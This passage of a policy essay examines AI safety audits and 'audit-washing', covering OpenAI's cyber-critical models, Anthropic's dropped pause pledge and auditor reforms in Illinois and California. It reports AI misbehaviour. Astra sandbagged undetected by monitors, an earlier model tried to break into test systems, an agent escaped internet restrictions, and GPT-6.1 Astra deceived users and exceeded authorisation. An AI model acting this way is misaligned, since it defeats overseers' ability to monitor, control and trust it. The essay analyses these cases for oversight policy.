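| 5 November | Releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers |

In the 2023 rules, OpenAI also promised to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in February 2025, two months before replacing it. The new framework rates a model's capability separately from its safeguards, so Astra's Critical rating does not prove that it would have failed the old test. OpenAI might have argued that the safeguards brought the risk down to medium. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new structure more sensible but objected that the document was not much of a commitment, because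 OpenAI said too little about how sure it had to be that safeguards worked.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed the 2025 rule. OpenAI announced stricter security controls along with its warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and some work on Astra continued under them. No full halt was necessary if those controls counted as adequate safeguards, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but eleven days after the warning it was still promising to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

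The rating changed the terms of release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. The company also trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitors that can stop it mid-task. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

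That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. They would still face OpenAI's other defences, such as programs that detect misuse and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. The 91.5% figure is not enough to judge whether the refusals and these other defences are together "sufficient".

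OpenAI also published unfavorable results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, however, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains.

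The worst rating OpenAI can give delayed and restricted the release, but the model was on sale 27 days after the first warning. The tests were not the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI attributes its August slowdown partly to the Hugging Face attack. It paused work on its most capable models again in September after another accident, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

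A bad result in a capability test can also help to sell the product. No employer wants a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, but some customers want a model that can break into well-protected software. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, classed as highly severe. Security teams pay for this ability, which is also the reason for the model's Critical rating. OpenAI therefore has a legitimate reason to release the model to some people, and a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

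### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but did not release it on schedule. Internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done.

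This is good evidence that a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a planned product that had a real improvement. Mint reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks.

But OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". This fits the claim that tests shift the question from whether to build something to how to repair it, though anyone would also want a test designed to find faults to lead to repairs.

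OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. It had just paused training, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. With less pressure, OpenAI might have made a different decision from the same test results.

OpenAI released a model with its highest danger rating and held back one that exceeded its instructions. This may make sense because a company can keep most customers away from a dangerous ability, while a model that misreports its own actions makes it harder for the company to tell whether its safeguards are working. Such a model is also a worse product. Amsterdam's welfare model and Amazon's hiring tool also did their jobs poorly, and their owners abandoned them.

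### Anthropic drops a promise

A developer can also change its promise about how it will respond to a bad result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

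Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The research centre GovAI was more forgiving, arguing in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not have kept. GovAI also welcomes the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises, although they rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

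GovAI's point about honesty matters for audit-washing because, while the pledge stood, a reader of an Anthropic system card could assume that the company would have paused if the tests had gone badly, and so take the release itself as a sign that they had gone well. Dropping the pledge removed a false reassurance if Anthropic would not have paused anyway, or a real protection for the public if it would have. Either way, a release is now weaker evidence of good test results than it seemed to be in January 2026.

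Companies' actions have also not always matched their promises. OpenAI had a written rule about halting development but let some work on Astra continue. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, long after it had dropped its pledge, though it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, does not loosen for one employer when another discriminates.

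### How far is a frontier model like a hiring tool?

A hiring tool has one main use, and an employer can refuse it. A general model has thousands of uses, so a developer that withholds it entirely also keeps it from translators, students and people who repair software. The developer can instead block a single use, as OpenAI did when it kept advanced cyber work from most customers. If that restriction works, it directly addresses the concern of someone who objects to Astra only because criminals could use it to attack computers. By contrast, narrowing the gap between a hiring tool's scores for men and women doesn't address the objection that no employer should judge applicants by their faces.

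The variety of uses also makes it easier to apply a favorable result to a use the test did not cover. Suppose a city wants to use a general model to decide which welfare applicants to investigate. The system card might report that the model cannot help an amateur make a known biological weapon and rarely exceeds its instructions. Neither finding would show whether the model wrongly flags women more often than men, or whether the city should rank applicants by suspicion at all. If officials cited the card as evidence that the model was safe, they would be using a frontier test much as some vendors use a bias audit. Khlaaf and West demand that models in defence systems meet the requirements for those systems, which would guard against the same mistake in the military.

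The harms also differ, since a bias audit usually counts applicants whom an employer has already assessed, while a capability test concerns disasters that are rare and may never have happened. This weakens the legitimation argument in one respect, because a capability test can measure a danger that opponents fear. People can object to face-reading software as pseudoscience without an audit, and a bias audit provides little evidence about that objection. But some opponents of Astra's release feared automated cyberattacks and needed to know whether the model could carry them out. OpenAI's tests gave them better evidence than they had before.

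The rarity of catastrophes can make false reassurance easier. If every major release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten releases in a row without one. A developer could cite that record as proof that its tests work, and critics would have no victims to cite in response.

The two are most alike in leaving the decision to the company. In New York, an employer can publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body settles disputes about such commitments before a model ships. Its example is Google's Gemini 3, whose upgraded "Deep Think" mode more than doubled the original's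 score on a reasoning test. Google had committed to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model. Many New York employers likewise told researchers that the audit law did not apply to them.

The argument therefore applies to objections that the tests don't cover, such as those to how developers obtain their data, to surveillance, or to private companies deciding how much risk everyone else must bear, because even a perfect score would not resolve them. It applies less well to objections about a dangerous ability that the tests measure, because the results can strengthen those objections. Campaigners for a pause need tests if they would stop development at a certain level of danger, but not if they think it should already have stopped.

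There is little evidence so far that the public takes frontier tests as approval. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) presented the Critical rating as a warning about the first model to pose such a risk. The clearest case of a passed test serving as permission is still Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose managers expected the city to cancel it if it failed. No outside body had threatened to cancel Astra, so its favorable results did not avert a cancellation. Frontier tests could serve as permission too if governments adopted OpenAI's November proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. A developer would then need a favorable result to continue, and would gain much more from a weak test.

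## Which reforms would make audits harder to misuse?

The more a company gains from passing an audit, the more reason it has to find a lenient auditor. Reformers therefore want to change who chooses auditors, who checks their work and what a company must do after a bad result. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of inspection. *Outsider Oversight*, by the computer scientist Deborah Raji and three researchers at Stanford, compares audit schemes in finance, food safety, health care and other fields. Raji and her colleagues warn that their survey is selective and that some reforms may work only in combination. Giving auditors better access, for instance, may achieve little if they are not independent.

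### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Research cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that car owners choose lenient inspectors and tend not to return to testing stations that give them bad results. Stations with more chances to sell the owner other services were also more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. Together with the Gujarat experiment, this is good evidence for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor, and for barring auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

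A law could also make companies change auditors every few years. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and research on rotation in financial auditing has produced mixed results.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, lists other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy. It doesn't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it suggests giving particular attention to insurers and regulators. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it wants accurate audits. But that incentive stops at the policy's limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $1 billion one.

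A regulator may have too few auditors to assign for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of these models. Some professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so a firm that specialised in frontier developers could easily exceed these thresholds. A regulator could assign auditors more easily in hiring software, where there are many more companies to audit.

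### Protecting researchers who have no contract

Researchers who work without a contract do not depend on a company's fees, but the company can threaten them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivers advertisements. The facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that monitored it. Companies can also suspend the accounts that researchers use for testing.

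*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a "safe harbor" from lawsuits and suspensions for people who test in good faith, report what they find responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Legislators could create one, and companies could adopt much of it now by changing their terms of service. Researchers might have to show after a dispute that they had met the conditions. Without conditions, any hacker could claim to be an auditor, but having to prove compliance later leaves honest researchers unsure when they begin whether they are protected.

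The evidence for legally protecting researchers comes from individual cases of researchers being threatened and from the findings of uninvited audits such as *Gender Shades*, rather than from a comparison of research with and without legal protection. This reform would mostly help audits that look for harm, because it stops companies from punishing researchers but doesn't make them hand over source code or applicants' records. Researchers can sometimes test a system without seeing its code. For example, the standards agency NIST tests facial recognition models through an interface that protects the companies' secrets.

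### Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

In every scheme in the *Outsider Oversight* survey where companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors must be accredited, meaning that a professional or official body has judged them competent.

Training seems to help. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent. But several studies of accountants and one of dentists found no improvement in quality from stricter licensing. An auditor who once met the standard for a licence can still carry out an unsound audit.

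The evidence for inspecting auditors' work is better. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at Enron, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. One study found that firms the board could inspect did better audits than firms it could not. Most of the firms it could not inspect audited foreign companies, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Another study found that the board's inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

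*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI, which could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It suggests that inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that test AI systems. Those organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory, though they would also face inspections.

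Inspectors would need a standard to check auditors against. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that writing fixed standards for AI is actively harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images in less than a year. They think a standard written for its launch would have been useless by the end of 2023. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards and give people harmed by AI systems a say. They also want auditors to examine how a company collects data, trains its models and treats safety, because some faults do not show in the finished model.

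A board would still have to choose between precise rules and flexible ones. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more specific, and another that found that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking. For hiring tools, a board could set some rules now, such as which groups to compare and how to report missing data, that would probably still make sense in five years. Thresholds for frontier models need revising more often, and each revision gives developers another chance to lobby. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the board's seats.

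### Publishing results without exposing secrets

New York City has no register of the bias audits that employers buy, so nobody can see which audits employers have kept private. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a register of all audit reports, with a summary of each available to the public or to approved applicants. In the earlier example of 100 hiring tools, a complete register would reveal the 55 unpublished audits. Auditors would have to register each audit at the start, because otherwise a company that expected a bad report could cancel the audit before the auditor wrote one.

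Compulsory publication has a mixed record. One study found that food businesses followed safety rules better when inspection results became public, but studies of similar schemes found no benefit. Restaurant grades in ten places were inflated and inconsistent, and the grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

Companies object that publication would expose trade secrets. For frontier models, a full report could also help someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer system. American financial regulation offers a compromise, in which the oversight board does not publish certain faults it finds in an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a company publish a summary, the auditor attest that it is fair, and arbitrators settle disputes over redactions. Arbitration might have helped readers of METR's heavily redacted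 assessment of Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that each report carry one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this for frontier developers. The auditor's conclusion would also lapse once changes to the model or its safeguards made that conclusion unreliable. Both measures would make it harder for a company to present a brief check of one version as proof that its products are safe.

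### Should the system exist at all?

A committee of benefit recipients in Amsterdam objected to Smart Check because it affected people's rights, regardless of its bias score. Better auditors would not have answered that objection, but three other reforms come closer to answering objections like it.

**Tests of validity and necessity** could require employers to show, before using a hiring tool, that it predicts job performance and that no simpler or less intrusive method would work as well. The coin toss sold as a hiring tool would fail the first test. Amsterdam provides some evidence for this reform, because the pilot that ended Smart Check tested both how well it worked and whether it was biased. But even if a tool passed both tests, some people might still object that nobody should make that kind of decision by prediction.

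The question also has to be precise enough for an auditor to answer. *Outsider Oversight* recommends starting from existing law. Instead of asking whether an advertising platform is biased, an auditor could ask whether it violates the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing. But precision can also help a company avoid the main issue. Clearview AI claimed that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, this claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained people's photographs.

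A law could require companies to act on audit findings by fixing serious faults by a set date or ceasing to use the system. It would also have to require repeat audits. Such audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. A duty to act gives companies more reason to put pressure on auditors, so it is risky to introduce while companies still choose their auditors. If repair is the only remedy in the law, the duty can also help make a contested system look acceptable, because a company that has made the required changes can say it has done everything the law requires.

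**Legislators can ban some uses outright.** The European Union's AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and prohibits anyone from building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. Both practices are illegal however accurate the system is. Bans answer the legitimation argument more directly than any other reform, because legislators decide whether to allow a use before an auditor can shift the discussion to repairs.

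The case for bans rests mainly on principle, since none of the research discussed here compares their effects with those of audits. A ban can also outlaw a use that would have done more good than harm. Bans still require auditors, because a vendor may claim that its software measures "engagement" and not emotion, and someone will have to examine the software to check that claim.

### What Illinois and California require

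In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. All of them must report serious safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

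The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework, sets its danger thresholds, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework, much as Google's assessors confirmed statements that Google had written. The law also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI.

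The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, within limits set by the law, and must explain its redactions. State officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version. This is a weaker check than letting a regulator read the full report and decide what the public may see.

A bad report does not automatically lead to a fine, but the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule could apply to some audit-washing, but a risk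 counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the rule would not cover a false claim that a model treats job applicants fairly.

California has concentrated on the quality of auditors. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, gives an existing state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and lose that status. According to the text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), these organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates that do not depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require anyone to have an audit or publish the results. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards instead.

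The table compares these laws with New York City's.

| | New York City | Illinois | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for certain hiring tools | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | No |
| Who picks the auditor? | The employer or vendor | The developer | The company |
| What must the company publish? | Selection rates and impact ratios | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing |
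| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under the audit law | No automatic penalty, but the state can sue over some violations | Nothing under this law |

The European Union relies heavily on self-assessment. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, check their own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, but the maker can often avoid one by following official standards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must have independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, the law presumes that developers that follow the code comply with the Act.

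Illinois requires audits but does not say who should accredit or inspect the auditors, while California will approve auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Another state could both require audits and approve the auditors, but companies would still pick their own auditors, the practice with the strongest evidence against it.

### What could a stricter law make worse?

An audit mandate can create a market for easy approval. If Illinois requires more audits than qualified auditors can do, developers will have to hire less qualified ones, who may rush the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend tracking the number of auditors and the quality of their work before demanding more from them. A government could also begin by requiring an audit of any AI system it buys for health care or defence.

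Certification may also shield companies from liability. An earlier version of California's SB 813 might have protected developers in civil lawsuits over models that an approved body had certified, according to a summary on a bill-tracking site (LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). That would have given developers a strong reason to seek the easiest certificate. A California Senate analysis lists Fathom, which also has a co-author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, as the source of the bill (California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026)).

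The final version is more cautious. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision still gives some weight to having had an audit and does not mention what the auditor found. A court would need to see the report to know whether the audit helps the company or the person suing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that giving companies broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

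Strict rules may favour large firms, because much of the cost of an audit does not depend on company size. *Outsider Oversight* cites an estimate that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron. That is about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, but 22% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers from the audit, though a small company can also build a dangerous model. Legislators could keep the exemption for most small companies and require an audit when one of their models reaches a stated level of danger, but someone would first have to test the model to determine whether it had reached that level.
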